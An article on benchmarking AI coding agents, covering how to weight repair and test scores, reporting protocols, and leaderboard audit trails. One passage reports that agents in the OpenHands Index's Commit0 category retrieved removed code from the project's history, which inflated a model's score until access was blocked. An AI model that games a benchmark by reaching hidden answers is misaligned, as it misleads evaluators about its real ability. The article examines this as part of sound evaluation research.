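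OpenHands publishes both an overall ranking and the results for each category in its OpenHands Index, to serve both kinds of reader. When the index launched in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was only slightly ahead of several cheaper rivals at repairing issues, but it and GPT-5.2-Codex were clearly ahead across the five categories. Claude models also had a wide lead on testing in the update three months later. A company that only wanted fixes for Python bugs could sensibly have chosen a cheaper model, while one that also wanted tests had a reason to pay more.

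Showing that separate scores could change a decision is much easier than showing that they have. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of their own protocol on maintenance decisions is still untested. They also describe Opad, a filter for automatic repairs whose impressive score made almost no practical difference. Opad rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled as overfitting, but when its developers built it into a repair tool, the tool correctly fixed only one more bug.

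### Choosing the weights

Anyone who combines the scores has to decide how much each one counts. If tests have weight w, between 0 and 1, then

**total = (1 − w) × repair score + w × test score**

Suppose agent A scores 80 on repair and 40 on tests, while agent B scores 72 and 60. Their totals are

**A: 80 − 40w**

**B: 72 − 12w**

B leads when 72 − 12w is greater than 80 − 40w, which happens when w is greater than 2/7. With the same measurements, A wins by 72 to 69.6 if tests count for a fifth of the total, and B wins by 66 to 60 if they count for half.

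The right weight w depends on what the user values, so no experiment can determine it. A company with its own testers may set w near zero, while one that wants every repair to come with a lasting test might set it at a half. If a leaderboard publishes only the total, both companies are left with the weight its maintainers chose.

In the SWE-Cycle results, GPT-5.4 scores 1.84 points higher than GLM-5.1 on repairs but 18.40 points lower on tests. GLM-5.1 therefore has the higher total whenever tests count for more than 1/11 (about 9%) of the total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats both models on both measures, so it ranks above them however readers weight the two.

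Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on how strict each benchmark is. Suppose a harder test benchmark cuts A's test score to 4 and B's to 6, a tenth of their earlier scores. B's test score is still 50% higher than A's, but B now leads overall only if tests count for more than four fifths of the total. An evaluator could therefore change the winner by switching to a harder benchmark without changing the weights.

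The same choice arises within a test score. Lu and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the share of wrong patches rejected and the share of correct patches accepted, which falls sharply if either share is low. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.1 on this measure and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 64.1, but GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead on joint validation, which requires every verdict on a task to be right.

A fault in one category also distorts the total score. In Commit0, one category of the OpenHands Index, agents rebuild a project after most of its code has been removed. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes how agents could find the missing code in the project's history. After OpenHands blocked access to that history, MiniMax-M2.5's Commit0 score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In an average of five categories, the fault would have added more than six points to the model's total. Because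 the category scores were also public, readers could see which one had changed.

### Where the money should go

Extra scores do not solve some problems, including memorized fixes and unstated requirements. The purpose-written tasks that OpenAI wants would address both, but at the 40 hours per task that FrontierCode's maintainers spent, a benchmark the size of Verified would take 20,000 hours.

A test-writing benchmark takes much less work to build if it reuses existing repair tasks, as SWT-Bench does, but it then inherits their vague descriptions and bad labels. Human graders avoid some of those faults but have to start again with every new model, while the same test suite can grade any number of models.

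If an evaluator can make only one improvement, repairing the existing graders seems the best place to start, because both the resolve rate and any test score built on the same tasks depend on them. OpenAI points out that AI agents now make flawed tasks easier to find, so repairs take less work. A new set of private tasks with one pass-or-fail result still wouldn't show which models write good tests, so the evaluator should decide before writing the tasks whether to grade tests too.

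### What to publish with a score

Wu and colleagues propose a minimum record for any claim about repairs. It can accompany an ordinary resolve rate and doesn't require a new benchmark.

| Part of the record | What the evaluator publishes |
|---|---|
| Task and exposure | The issue, any changes to its wording, the model's version and known training cut-off, and the tests and feedback that the agent saw |
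| Candidate patches | How many patches the system wrote, how it chose one, and its limits on time and spending |
| Tests | Where each test came from, what it is for, and the source of its expected result |
| Execution | Software versions, commands, the result of every test, retries and skipped tests |
| Judgement | The evidence for each verdict, the reviewers' disagreements and the undecided cases |
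| Totals | The number of patches at every stage, the variation between runs, and the cost of checking |

The rule for undecided cases can change a result considerably. Suppose reviewers examine 100 passing patches and judge 70 correct and 10 incorrect, but can't decide on 20. The share of correct patches is between 70% and 90%. An evaluator who drops the undecided cases would report 87.5%, close to the top of that range, and readers couldn't see the uncertainty.

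Wu and colleagues also want anyone who tests a patch filter to report how many correct patches it keeps, as well as how many wrong ones it rejects. They cite a set of 1,988 patches from an older repair tool, of which researchers had labelled only 83 correct. A filter that rejected every patch in the set would be right 96% of the time but useless, because it would keep none of the correct ones.

Results for a filter should include the cost of running it, so that a team can compare that cost with the work the filter saves. Across several repair tools, the PRISM filter reduced the total number of patches that someone would have to inspect before finding the first correct one from 609 to 537, or by about 12%.

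The protocol separates checks that use the reference patch from checks that could be run while the issue is still open. The first kind is suitable only for auditing benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest running both kinds on the same tasks to measure how much the verdicts depend on hindsight. The 18.4-point change in SWE-Judge's marks is one such measurement.

*ExecCritic* (2026), a study of agents that write tests to improve their repairs, follows several of these practices. It reports how reliably the agents write tests separately from how many issues they resolve. If an agent fails to write a usable test, its original patch still goes to the official graders and counts in the total. Leaving out these failed attempts would have made the method look better than it was. The study also accounts separately for the cost of generating the tests.

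Ganhotra's rule, from November 2026, is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, hidden requirements, leakage checks and a score on a cleaner subset, along with what reviewers removed and how much uncertainty remains. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the findings of its Pro audit but not its verdict on each task. So outsiders can't exclude the tasks that OpenAI considers broken and recalculate a model's score.

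Some of these disclosures could make a public benchmark easier to game. A list of unstated requirements would reveal to future models which function names and error messages the tests require. The list is still worth publishing for an old benchmark whose tests are already public. For a new benchmark, the evaluator could publish the number of affected tasks and give the details to independent reviewers.

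Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe what the test contained. A company can keep its tasks secret to protect them from contamination and still publish how many there are, who checked them and how often the grader was wrong.
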